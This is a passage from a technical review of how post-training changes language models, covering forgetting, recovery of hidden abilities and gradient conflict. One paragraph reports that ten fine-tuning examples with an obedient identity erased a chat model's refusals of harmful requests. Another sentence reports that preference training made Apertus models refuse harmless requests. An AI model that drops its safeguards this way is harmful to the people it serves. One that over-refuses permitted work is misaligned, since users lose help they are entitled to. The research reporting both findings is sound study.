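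### Ratings and accuracy

LIMA's evidence came from preference ratings, and raters can prefer a wrong answer. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 per cent of the test problems and the GSM8K copy 46.5 per cent. But GPT-4o, using the LIMA team's judging prompt, preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4 per cent of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24 per cent. On questions that require combining two facts, the judge preferred the more accurate model, so ratings are not always misleading, but they can't establish that a lightly tuned model is as capable as a heavily tuned one.

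The same experiments tested whether a few examples are enough. Format errors nearly levelled off after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. But reasoning errors kept falling up to the full 7,500 GSM8K problems, and accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples.

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested new knowledge with 100 news events from after the model's training cutoff. With the relevant event in the prompt, the base model correctly answered 34 per cent of two-step questions about it. A copy first trained on two-step questions about older facts correctly answered 71 per cent. This training may have taught the model a format, as a defender of the hypothesis could argue, but if splitting a question into parts counts as format, so does much of what people ordinarily call reasoning.

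### How much information adaptation takes

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* measures program length to avoid the dispute over words. A task's complexity, given a model, is the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with access to the model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or new weights, all in compressed form. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many hard tasks need only short programs once a pretrained model is available.

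A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough for Olmo 3 32B, taken before midtraining, to reach 72.2 per cent on GSM8K. The unmodified base models in the study scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent. This is the best evidence so far that pretraining supplies most of the ability, and it doesn't depend on anyone's preferences among answers. It also weakens the inference from Raghavendra's rising curves, because a model that improves with more examples may still be learning to use an ability it already has.

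Higher scores required much longer programs. Getting Olmo 3 32B to 78.4 per cent took a program of about 151 kilobytes, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. SmolLM3, with three billion parameters, reached its best score of 58.4 per cent only with a program of 6.2 gigabytes, about the size of the model itself. Its official post-trained version scored 82.8 per cent, but its post-training had included GSM8K's training problems. Better short programs may also exist, since the method gives only upper limits on complexity. On present evidence, the hypothesis holds for moderately good performance on many tasks, but not for the best performance these models can reach.

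## Which abilities fall and which rise after post-training

Accuracy on a test can stay almost the same after post-training even though many individual answers change. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with its instruction-tuned version on 19 subjects such as law, history and economics. The tuned model's accuracy was about one percentage point lower. But after a correction for guessing, 6.6 per cent of the questions had gone from right to wrong and 5.7 per cent from wrong to right. The gains nearly offset the losses in the average, but they don't help a user who asks a question the model now gets wrong.

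### Counting gains and losses separately

Harmon and colleagues define forgetting as the share of all questions that a model answers correctly before training and wrongly afterwards. Backward transfer is the share it answers wrongly before and correctly afterwards, so the change in accuracy is backward transfer minus forgetting. They count gains in mathematics as backward transfer, even though post-training usually covers mathematics directly.

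*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) instead divides the lost answers by the number that were right to begin with, which can give a very different result. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B solved 3.7 per cent of a set of mathematics problems that require a written answer. After instruction tuning, the model lost 1.6 per cent of the set, which is over two-fifths of the problems it had solved before.

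Guessing complicates both measures on multiple-choice tests, because a lucky guess before training can become an unlucky one afterwards. Suppose that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among k options. For each lucky guess, it makes k − 1 wrong ones on average. If its accuracy is a, its wrong answers make up 1 − a of the test and its lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/(k − 1). Harmon and colleagues multiply the lucky guesses before training by the error rate after it:

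forgetting by chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

They subtract this from the raw forgetting. For example, if accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80 to 70 per cent, lucky guesses make up 0.20/3, or 6.7 per cent, of the answers before training. Multiplying by the later error rate of 0.30 gives 2 per cent, so raw forgetting of 10 per cent becomes 8 per cent. Both the preprint and the published paper give "about 6%" for this example, which doesn't match the formula. Raw forgetting is 10 per cent only if no answers went from wrong to right. If 2 per cent did, it would be 12 per cent.

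The correction for guessing is probably too small. It assumes that a question the model guessed before training is no more likely than any other to be answered wrongly afterwards. But a model that still doesn't know the answer has to guess again, and with four options it will be wrong three times out of four. Consider a model that scores 80 per cent before and after training, with no change in what it knows. It guesses on 26.7 per cent of the questions. If it guesses afresh each time, 5 per cent of all questions go from right to wrong by chance (0.267 × 1/4 × 3/4). The correction subtracts only 1.3 per cent, so 3.7 per cent of all questions still appear to have been forgotten.

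Real models often repeat their guesses, so the error is probably smaller in practice. Harmon and colleagues also made a stricter count, including only questions on which two of a model's three runs agreed, and found the same trends. The last round of reinforcement learning seems to have barely changed the reasoning model INTELLECT-2, yet the model still had 1.3 per cent forgetting and 1.4 per cent backward transfer. Differences of about one percentage point between models therefore mean little.

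### What instruction tuning changes

The study covers nearly 30 pairs of models before and after a training stage. The tests are 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, split into about 100 subjects and tasks, plus six sets of mathematics problems with written answers. Harmon and colleagues sorted them into groups. These are the percentages of questions lost and gained in instruction tuning, corrected for guessing:

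| Group | Qwen2.5 7B: lost / gained | Qwen2.5 32B: lost / gained | Llama 3.1 8B: lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 16.5 / 5.2 | 15.2 / 3.0 | 25.3 / 3.9 |
| Knowledge | 15.0 / 7.5 | 15.3 / 7.7 | 20.6 / 10.8 |
| Language | 9.2 / 8.3 | 8.6 / 8.3 | 10.4 / 8.9 |
| Liberal arts | 6.6 / 5.7 | 5.3 / 4.6 | 7.6 / 9.8 |
| Common sense | 5.4 / 17.5 | 3.7 / 7.5 | 6.9 / 11.2 |
| Science and technology | 5.4 / 11.9 | 4.4 / 9.5 | 5.9 / 15.1 |
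| Logic | 8.4 / 14.6 | 4.6 / 9.0 | 10.9 / 17.0 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 4.2 / 19.0 | 4.5 / 15.9 | 7.3 / 19.3 |
| Mathematics, written answers | 2.6 / 18.7 | 3.9 / 18.6 | 1.6 / 11.8 |
| All | 8.2 / 11.0 | 6.7 / 8.2 | 10.8 / 11.4 |

Gains exceed losses overall and are largest in mathematics. The heaviest losses are in culture and knowledge, but both names are broader than the tasks they cover. "Culture" consists of two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations. "Knowledge" includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories, along with two sets of miscellaneous facts. Most of the history, geography, law and science questions are in the liberal arts and science groups, where losses are much smaller. The results are therefore weak evidence that instruction tuning damages a model's general knowledge of the world.

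The gains are also harder to interpret because the base and tuned models had different prompts. Harmon and colleagues gave the base models a few solved examples to show them the format, but gave the tuned models only instructions, which told them to reason step by step. On MMLU, a large four-option test of school and university subjects, the base models had to answer without written reasoning. MMLU supplies most of the subjects in the multiple-choice mathematics group, so some of that group's gain may come from letting the tuned models write out their reasoning. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the backward transfer to easier access to what the base model already knew.

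### Reasoning training and narrow data

The same measures show much larger differences between kinds of training data. All the figures below are percentages of questions across the groups.

| Training | Resulting model | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.4 |
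| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ-32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much mixed data | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data on code | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| Training on mathematics | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

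Reasoning training that starts from a base model causes about as much forgetting as instruction tuning, but produces far larger gains in mathematics. Among the mathematics problems that required written answers, QwQ-32B learned to solve 54.8 per cent and lost the ability to solve 1.1 per cent.

At the other extreme, OpenMath2's average score, corrected for guessing, fell from 54.5 to 21.1 per cent, even though it gained 14.6 per cent of the written mathematics problems. Harmon and colleagues conclude that a broad mix of training data tends to reduce forgetting. They found no systematic difference between SFT and reinforcement learning, but the models they compared also differ in starting point, subjects and amount of data, which could easily hide a real difference.

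Some of the heavy losses are failures to answer in the required form. The code-trained Nemotron models sometimes put the answer inside a Python program, or gave a number when the test required the letter of an option. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which lost 21.4 per cent of the questions, sometimes wrote random text in several languages. When Harmon and colleagues had another language model read the answers, the results looked less extreme, but the overall trends stayed the same.

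### Model size

Larger models forget less in these comparisons. Forgetting in instruction tuning affected 8.5 per cent of all questions for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 6.7 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter version. The larger base model also answered more questions correctly, so the difference is greater as a share of each base model's correct answers, at about 17 per cent for the smaller model and 9 per cent for the larger. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, forgetting also fell with size, from 13.0 to 8.4 per cent of all questions.

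The paper is inconsistent about whether backward transfer also rises with model size. In both the preprint and the published version, one sentence reports an increase, but a figure caption and the summary of the same results report a decrease. The numbers do not support an increase. From the smallest model to the largest, backward transfer was 10.5, 11.0, 8.9 and 8.2 per cent for Qwen2.5, and 7.4, 9.3, 8.6 and 7.6 per cent for the Coder models. Much of the decline in Qwen2.5 is probably because larger models have fewer wrong answers left to correct.

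### The earlier picture of heavy forgetting

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported a much bleaker result in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned models of one to seven billion parameters on five tasks in sequence: simplifying text, replying with empathy, writing questions, explaining how two sentences relate, and writing headlines. They trained the models on each task using only that task's data.

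| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 37.3% | 24.1% |
| Alpaca-7B | 39.3% | 29.9% |
| BLOOMZ-7.1B | 33.1% | 25.6% |
| BLOOMZ-1.1B | 27.2% | 23.8% |

Three of the four models ended at about 25 per cent, the score expected from random guessing. BLOOMZ-7.1B's reading comprehension score also fell, from 48.8 to 33.1 per cent.

Luo and colleagues found that larger models forgot more, the opposite of the trend in the newer study. They suggest that the small models forgot less because they started with little knowledge. MMLU scores, corrected for guessing, started at about 3 per cent for BLOOMZ-1.1B and 11 per cent for BLOOMZ-7.1B. Both ended near zero, so the experiment can't show which size is more robust.

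The breadth of the training data probably explains much of the remaining difference between the two studies. Luo's models were trained on one kind of short answer at a time, whereas developers of general assistants mix many tasks and often include the mathematics, science and general questions that benchmarks test. Alpaca, which is LLaMA-7B tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, kept more of its accuracy than LLaMA did when both were trained on the five tasks. Adding 10,000 of those instructions to the five tasks also helped LLaMA. Its score on the humanities part of MMLU fell from 34.7 to 30 per cent with them and to 26.8 per cent without them.

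Prior instruction tuning did not always protect against these losses. BLOOMZ, the instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, lost more on MMLU than BLOOM did, and both ended at about 25 per cent. BLOOMZ had started higher, so its larger loss doesn't show that the earlier tuning made it more fragile. Still, the evidence for a protective effect comes mainly from Alpaca.

Released models also look better because developers test many versions and usually publish one that does well on common benchmarks, while researchers studying forgetting report whatever damage they find. The heavy losses of OpenMath2 and the Nemotron code models suggest that narrow data still cause similar forgetting in newer models. The results of Harmon and colleagues are therefore good evidence that developers can avoid heavy forgetting, but they don't show that fine-tuning is harmless by default.

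### A current model before and after post-training

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a Swiss family of open models, gives scores for both the base and the finished versions. These are some of the tests that appear in both sets:

| Test | 8B base | 8B finished | 70B base | 70B finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, harder academic questions | 38.5 | 48.8 | 43.8 | 56.4 |
| AGIEval, exam questions | 37.2 | 45.4 | 43.9 | 50.6 |
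| GSM8K, school mathematics | 66.2 | 78.5 | 70.7 | 85.0 |
| BBH, mixed reasoning tasks | 60.2 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 66.0 |
| MBPP, short Python programs | 50.6 | 51.8 | 56.4 | 61.4 |
| HumanEval, Python functions | 81.8 | 68.8 | 84.6 | 70.3 |

Most scores rose, but the comparison is rough because the Apertus team tested the post-trained models with a chat template and the base models without one. The drop on HumanEval is especially doubtful because the post-trained scores count one attempt per problem, while the base scores may use a more lenient scoring rule. In the same tables, Llama 3.1 8B drops from 75.7 to 65.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B from 93.5 to 88.3, which also suggests a difference in scoring.

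The team's stage-by-stage results are easier to interpret, because each stage starts from the model before it and the tests stay the same:

| Test | 70B after SFT | After reinforcement learning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 75.1 | 72.0 | 77.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 46.3 | 44.4 | 56.9 |
| BBH | 72.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 |
| ACPBench, planning | 38.3 | 49.7 | 63.6 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 83.5 | 90.8 | 89.8 |

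Reinforcement learning improved planning and instruction following but lowered both academic scores. Preference training then raised both scores above their levels before reinforcement learning, although it probably didn't teach the model the missing facts. Answer length may be part of the explanation. On chat questions, reinforcement learning shortened the average reply from 367 to 253 tokens, and the first part of preference training, DPO on a fixed set of answers, lengthened it to 495. If the model's test answers changed in the same way, it had less room to work through a question after reinforcement learning and more after DPO. The 8.5-point drop on BBH during preference training shows that a later stage can also undo an earlier gain.

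### What multiple-choice tests miss

The largest loss in the Apertus report was in the ability to find and use information in long texts, which the RULER benchmark measures. After SFT on sequences of at most 16,384 tokens, the 8B model's RULER score at 262,144 tokens fell from 54.8 to 8.3. Its scores on short texts held steady, so short tests didn't detect the loss. The team added a separate round of fine-tuning on long sequences to repair the damage.

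Picking out the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is easier for a model than writing one. Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, fine-tuned many checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model on single tasks. Training on classification, where the answer is a label, lowered scores on writing summaries and questions by 61.4 per cent on average. Training on writing left classification scores unchanged, but the base model had classified at chance level, so it had no classification ability to lose.

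Gains can also look very different when a model has to write its own answer. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) uses human graders to test literary and linguistic analysis. Mistral's Ministral 3 14B scored 2.5 per cent as a base model and 34.9 per cent after instruction tuning. The two versions had different prompts and output limits, and the base model probably had far more knowledge than it could express in an acceptable answer.

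Multiple-choice tests also can't measure how complete an answer is. *CapTrack* (2026), which tracks changes in behaviour as well as knowledge, measured how fully models fine-tuned on legal data covered what a good response should contain. After instruction tuning, coverage fell by 0.9 per cent for Qwen models, 14.1 per cent for Llama and 18.5 per cent for Google's Gemma. The models' understanding of a supplied text declined only slightly.

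The preference stages made both sizes of Apertus 1.5 much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, although most of their benchmark scores improved.

A consistent fall in a score is not always caused by forgetting. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of models trained to reason in Greek, all 12 fine-tuned versions scored about three points lower on common sense. A further control ruled out catastrophic forgetting, which the consistent drop had suggested.

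## Whether a lost ability is erased or only harder to reach

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports that the Greek models' common-sense scores fell when they reasoned at length but rose by 1.7 points when they answered the same 300 questions with a single letter. Scores varied by as much as 7.7 points between training runs that differed only in their random seed, so the rise isn't evidence of improvement. But a real loss of common sense should have lowered the single-letter scores too.

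A score can fall after fine-tuning because training has overwritten the weights that stored an ability, or because the ability remains but the prompt no longer brings it out. To tell these cases apart, researchers can try to restore the ability without teaching it again, by changing the prompt, adding a few examples to it, retraining the model very briefly or altering its activations. If the ability returns and the intervention contained too little information to teach it, the ability must have survived in the weights.

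A failed attempt to recover an ability is weaker evidence than a successful one. One of the Greek models never followed an instruction to reason in English on 1,000 Greek questions, though its base model always had, and rewording the instruction made no difference. But it did reason in English for 99.3 per cent of questions written in English. A changed format can also make a model look worse than it is. Requiring letter-only answers to logic questions lowered a base model's score to 29.6 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

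### Inferring the task from the prompt

Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan proposed an explanation for such hidden abilities in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). On their account, a language model implicitly infers which task a prompt poses, and fine-tuning biases this inference toward the tasks in the fine-tuning data. Making the prompt less like that data, for example by translating it into another language, can then bring back the old behaviour.

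The idea can be written as a mixture:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(task | prompt) × P(answer | task, prompt)

The sum runs over all the tasks that the prompt might pose. In an invented example, the prompt is "hot → cold, tall → short, early →". A base model will probably treat it as a list of opposites and write "late", but an assistant might treat it as a message and comment on the list. The table shows two ways the probability of "late" could fall from 86 to 23 per cent.

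| Model and prompt | Probability of the opposites task | "Late", if the task is opposites | "Late", if it is another task | "Late" overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Ability hidden | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Ability erased | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Ability hidden, better prompt | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Ability erased, perfect prompt | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

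Both damaged models get the same score with the original prompt. A prompt that makes the task clearer raises the first model's score to 77 per cent, but no prompt of this kind can raise the second model's above 25 per cent. The "Q: … A:" format in the earlier quiz example worked the same way, by changing the probability of the task without changing the knowledge.

### Adding and subtracting a task

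The formula describes a model's output, but the network doesn't have to compute the two factors separately. In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for the first factor inside the network. They used function vectors, which summarise the internal signals a model uses to identify its task.

To extract a function vector, researchers gave a model several examples with shuffled labels, which usually leads to a wrong answer. They then replaced the output of one attention head (a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one) at a time with that head's average output over correctly labelled examples. The function vector is the sum of these average outputs for the ten heads whose replacement did most to restore the right answer.

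Jiang's team fine-tuned four chat models on one task after another and tested them on other tasks, including HellaSwag, in which a model picks the likeliest continuation of a passage. Adding the original model's function vector for HellaSwag raised the score by an average of 7.3 points in one set of tests, though this was the best result from five possible layers. Subtracting the function vector of the latest training task raised another HellaSwag score from 39.5 to 49.1. The subtraction is stronger evidence that the ability survived, because it supplied no information about HellaSwag. But all four models had scored at least 57.9 before fine-tuning, so the recovery was partial, and some of the ability may have been erased.

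Solved examples in the prompt are a common way to bring out an ability, but they didn't help Llama-2-7B-chat after it had trained on a series of classification tasks. Its HellaSwag score fell by 10.5 points without examples. With five examples it fell by 34.7 points to 24.2 per cent, about what guessing among the four options would give. Jiang and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the examples now evoking the recently trained task. If so, a few-shot test can make an ability look erased when it is only harder to reach.

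### Small models with known procedures

Nobody fully understands how a large model does common-sense reasoning, so it is hard to check whether the procedure remains after fine-tuning. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, avoided this problem by studying small transformers and simple tasks such as counting letters.

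One network learned in pretraining to count mainly the a's in a string and was then fine-tuned to count the b's. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a's, so the network could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. Its accuracy at counting a's collapsed, but after fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored that accuracy and made the network worse at counting b's. A linear probe, which is a simple model trained to read information from a network's internal activity, could still recover the number of a's.

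Jain's team call this kind of small change on top of an intact procedure a "wrapper". A wrapper doesn't always form. The researchers also studied a related network, whose counting procedure they had written directly into the weights. Its attention shifted away from the a's when they trained it with a higher learning rate and on strings where the add-one shortcut didn't work.

They also tested short retraining. They pretrained small language models to write children's stories, some with plot twists, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. They then trained these models to write twists again, alongside a control model that had never seen any in pretraining. Many recovery experiments lack such a control. The table compares the control with one of the fine-tuned models that also started at 12 per cent.

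| Stories with a twist | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to stop writing twists | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Model that had never seen twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The first model relearned faster than the control, so something useful had survived. But the control also reached 31 per cent after 30 steps, so quick relearning alone doesn't prove that an old ability was there. Nearly all the percentages that Jain and colleagues report are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only about 16 stories. The training loss also supports the conclusion that something survived, because the fine-tuned models' loss dropped within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

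### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Arbitrary facts are a cleaner test, because nobody can work out one person's birthday from another's. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent.

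To see what remained, Zheng and colleagues retrained checkpoints from this training for one pass through half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100 per cent for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and was still 96 per cent for the last one. The retraining questions didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept almost all the facts. They call this kind of drop "spurious forgetting" and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply knowledge to a particular task. But half of the old questions is a lot of data, so the experiment doesn't show that a handful of examples would have been enough.

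In another of their experiments, ten examples that gave Llama-2-7B-chat a new, fully obedient identity cut its safety score on harmful requests from 100 per cent to zero. Training on ten refusals then brought the score back to about 99 per cent. This is weaker evidence that the original safety training had survived, because refusing is a single behaviour that a model might learn from ten examples without earlier safety training. A control like the one in the story experiment would help settle whether it had survived.

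The amount of retraining matters for the same reason. In *CapTrack*, preference training after instruction tuning recovered part of what the models had lost. But this training used 126,000 examples, so the models may have relearned some of those abilities.

### When the loss becomes permanent

In the 2024 paper *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested whether hidden knowledge eventually disappears. They fine-tuned Llama-2 models for ten passes through a set of instructions and tried to restore the models at different stages with one pass through ordinary web text. The web text had as many tokens as the instruction set. To avoid teaching the models anything new, they chose about 40,000 passages that an earlier LLaMA model already predicted well.

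Restored models from the early passes matched or exceeded the base model on MMLU and on ARC, a set of science questions. Restored models from the late passes improved but stayed clearly below the base model. Zhang and colleagues call the early losses pseudo-forgetting and the late ones actual forgetting. They link the late losses to overconfidence and to memorising the fine-tuning data.

All the restored models, including the late ones, predicted unseen web text about as well as the base model, but some of the knowledge had not returned. A normal pretraining loss is therefore not enough to show that a model has recovered.

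In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the same order of events in much smaller models. They trained a transformer on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only half of the rules. The model soon stopped using the omitted rules in its output. But it still treated phrases built with those rules as equivalent to their permitted counterparts, and could still use them to predict the next token. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

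Lowering the learning rate delayed the loss of the internal representations more than the loss of the old output. The optimiser changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step. If the changes keep pointing the same way, a weight moves by about ηt in t steps. If their directions are random, they partly cancel and it moves by only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a fixed distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. The loss of the old output followed the first rule, and the loss of the internal representations followed the second. Halving the learning rate would therefore double the time before the model stops using the deleted rules, but quadruple the time before it loses its internal representations of them. The researchers conclude that a steady push from the fine-tuning data suppresses the old behaviour, while accumulated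 random changes erase the underlying representations.

They saw a similar pattern in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. It largely stopped writing French long before step 100. Its internal representations of French deteriorated only after about step 100, when it also became less able to use a French passage to predict English text. Returning French to the training data before that point restored the language immediately, but doing so afterwards was much less effective. The 100-step figure is specific to this small model. In code models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, Luo, Lee and colleagues found a similar separation between the loss of output and the loss of representations only in some cases.

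Evidence from inside a fine-tuned model needs a comparison with the base model, because a model can contain information that it was never able to use. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models on rare facts from their pretraining data. Internal probes scored 84 per cent on these facts, while the models' answers scored 54 per cent. The base models may also have been unable to express these facts, so fine-tuning may not have caused any of this gap.

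### Removing a shared shift

In the biography experiment, nearly all the old answers disappeared at once, which suggests a common cause. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces such a collapse to a shift that all the old facts share. For example, suppose a model gives the right city a score of 5, the next-best city 3 and a company name 2. If training on facts about companies adds 4 to the score of every company name, the company name now has the highest score, 6, and becomes the model's answer. The right city still scores higher than every other city, so the fact is intact even though the model no longer gives it as the answer.

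Palit and colleagues tested this explanation on OLMo 2 1B, using facts that it had answered correctly before fine-tuning. In one run, the model learned facts about invented people, with companies, cities, countries and languages assigned at random. Recall of the old facts collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new ones. Recall then recovered as the model learned the new facts, even though the training data contained none of the old ones. It later declined slowly. In another run, the model learned which companies made certain real products, and recall of the old facts never recovered. They suggest that the shared shift remained useful in the second run because the kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer. They acknowledge that the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways.

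They then calculated how fine-tuning had changed each weight matrix and removed the largest component of that change, its top singular direction. This restored most of the lost facts in both runs, whereas removing a random component of the same size had no effect. The main objection to recovery by retraining is that it may teach the old facts again. This edit can't have done so, because it needs only the weights from before and after fine-tuning. It also reduced recall of the new facts, and it didn't stop the slow decline in the first run, which Palit's team attribute to lasting changes in individual facts.

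Some permanent loss may be unavoidable. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing pretraining data into fine-tuning greatly reduces forgetting, but that a model's limited capacity sets a lower bound on it. Once a network has no capacity left, it can store new facts only by losing some old ones, and a better prompt can't recover those.

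## How training on narrow data interferes with other abilities

A network with plenty of spare capacity can still forget, because a training step that lowers the loss on one data set can raise the loss on another. Whether the second loss rises depends on the slope and curvature of both losses at the model's current weights.

### One training step, and many

Let L_ft be the loss on the fine-tuning data and L_pre the loss on pretraining text. The gradient of a loss has one entry for each weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. In the simplest kind of training, each step moves the weights against the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, g_ft, with step size η:

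new weights = old weights − η g_ft

For a small step, the pretraining loss changes by approximately

−η (g_pre · g_ft) + (η²/2) g_ftᵀ H g_ft

The inner product g_pre · g_ft multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, training on either data set changes the weights in broadly the same direction, and a small enough step lowers both losses. If it is negative, the step raises the pretraining loss. H is the matrix of second derivatives of L_pre, so the second term measures how sharply that loss curves along the direction of the step.

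Liu and colleagues add up these changes over a whole fine-tuning run. They replace the exact curvature with C, the greatest curvature of L_pre in the region that training passes through. They also use the fact that, with small enough steps, each one lowers L_ft by at least η/2 times the squared length of its gradient. The squared gradients therefore can't add up to much unless the fine-tuning loss has a long way to fall. The result is an upper limit on forgetting:

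rise in L_pre ≤ −η Σ (g_pre · g_ft) + Cη [L_ft(start) − L_ft(lowest)]

The first term measures how much the two data sets conflict along the path of training. It can be negative, and then fine-tuning improves the model on web text too. The second term is small when the base model already predicts the demonstrations about as well as any setting of the weights could. It grows with the step size and with the curvature of the pretraining loss.

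The derivation assumes plain gradient descent and a smooth loss, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that these assumptions hold throughout a large language model. It also gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't predict how much a particular model will forget. But it does help interpret experiments. Their model had a higher loss on web pages after training on science questions (3.20) than after training on LIMA (2.90). Longer training at a higher learning rate could explain this difference, even if science questions conflict no more with web text than LIMA does. The science run had about 855 steps at a peak learning rate of 0.00009, while the LIMA run had about 63 steps at 0.00002. Steps multiplied by peak rate come to about 60 times as much for the science run.

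### Moving away from a minimum

If pretraining has brought the model close to a minimum of L_pre, then g_pre is close to zero, so the first-order term nearly vanishes and the change in L_pre depends mainly on the curvature. Moving a distance d in a direction with curvature λ raises L_pre by λd²/2.

| Distance moved | Rise in loss, curvature 100 | Rise in loss, curvature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
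| 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.00125 |

A weight change of the same size does a hundred times more harm in the first direction than in the second, and halving the change reduces the harm to a quarter. The distance between the base and fine-tuned weights is therefore a poor predictor of how much the model forgets unless we also know the direction.

Fine-tuning conflicts with the pretraining objective as soon as the model leaves the minimum. In the steep direction, moving 0.05 raises the pretraining loss by 0.125, and moving another 0.05 raises it by a further 0.375, because the loss gets steeper with distance from the minimum. A real base model is not exactly at a minimum, since developers stop pretraining when the budget runs out, but the example explains why early fine-tuning steps can be nearly harmless and later ones harmful.

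### Why narrow data are the problem

Suppose a new task requires two weights, a and b, to add up to 1, and an old task requires a to be 0. Both weights start at 0. The loss on the new task has the same slope for a and b, so gradient descent raises them equally and stops at a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. The model now performs the new task perfectly but has become worse at the old one, even though a = 0 and b = 1 would have satisfied both.

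These two solutions both have zero loss on the new data, so the loss can't distinguish them. A single example of the old task would have distinguished them by pushing a back towards 0. Pretraining data contain such examples for a vast range of abilities. If cookery pages change a weight in a way that makes the model worse at chemistry, chemistry pages in the same batch or a later one will push it back. A fine-tuning set of only cookery questions has no such correction, so the optimiser can make any change that affects only other abilities.

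Conflict between gradients predicts which answers a model loses. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models on questions they had answered wrongly, then retested them on questions they had answered correctly. For each old question, they computed the inner product between its gradient and the gradient of the new training set. Among the questions with negative products, they compared the most negative third with the least negative third. On MMLU, Qwen2.5 7B forgot 36.0 per cent of the most negative third and 0.9 per cent of the least negative. The prediction failed in one case, Llama 3.2 3B on medical questions, where the model forgot 12.6 per cent of the most negative third and 11.1 per cent of the least negative.

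Yang and colleagues also froze every weight for which the old and new gradients pointed in opposite directions, roughly half the weights in the Qwen models. Ordinary training made Qwen2.5 7B forget 17.5 per cent of the MMLU questions it had known. With the conflicting weights frozen, it forgot none and learned 41.6 per cent of the new answers, compared with 28.0 per cent under ordinary training. This is good evidence that the conflict causes the forgetting, but the method used gradients from the same questions that the researchers then used to measure forgetting.

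People who fine-tune a released model usually can't calculate g_pre because they don't have its pretraining data. In *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) have the original model generate substitute data. They search for sequences on which a trial fine-tuning step changes the model most, then steer the real updates at right angles to the gradient from those sequences. Across six models, this improved average accuracy by 3.5 per cent and reduced forgetting by 3.7 per cent compared with the best earlier methods. The gain may be modest partly because this adjustment removes only the conflict term, and a large step can still do harm through curvature.

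### Feature distortion

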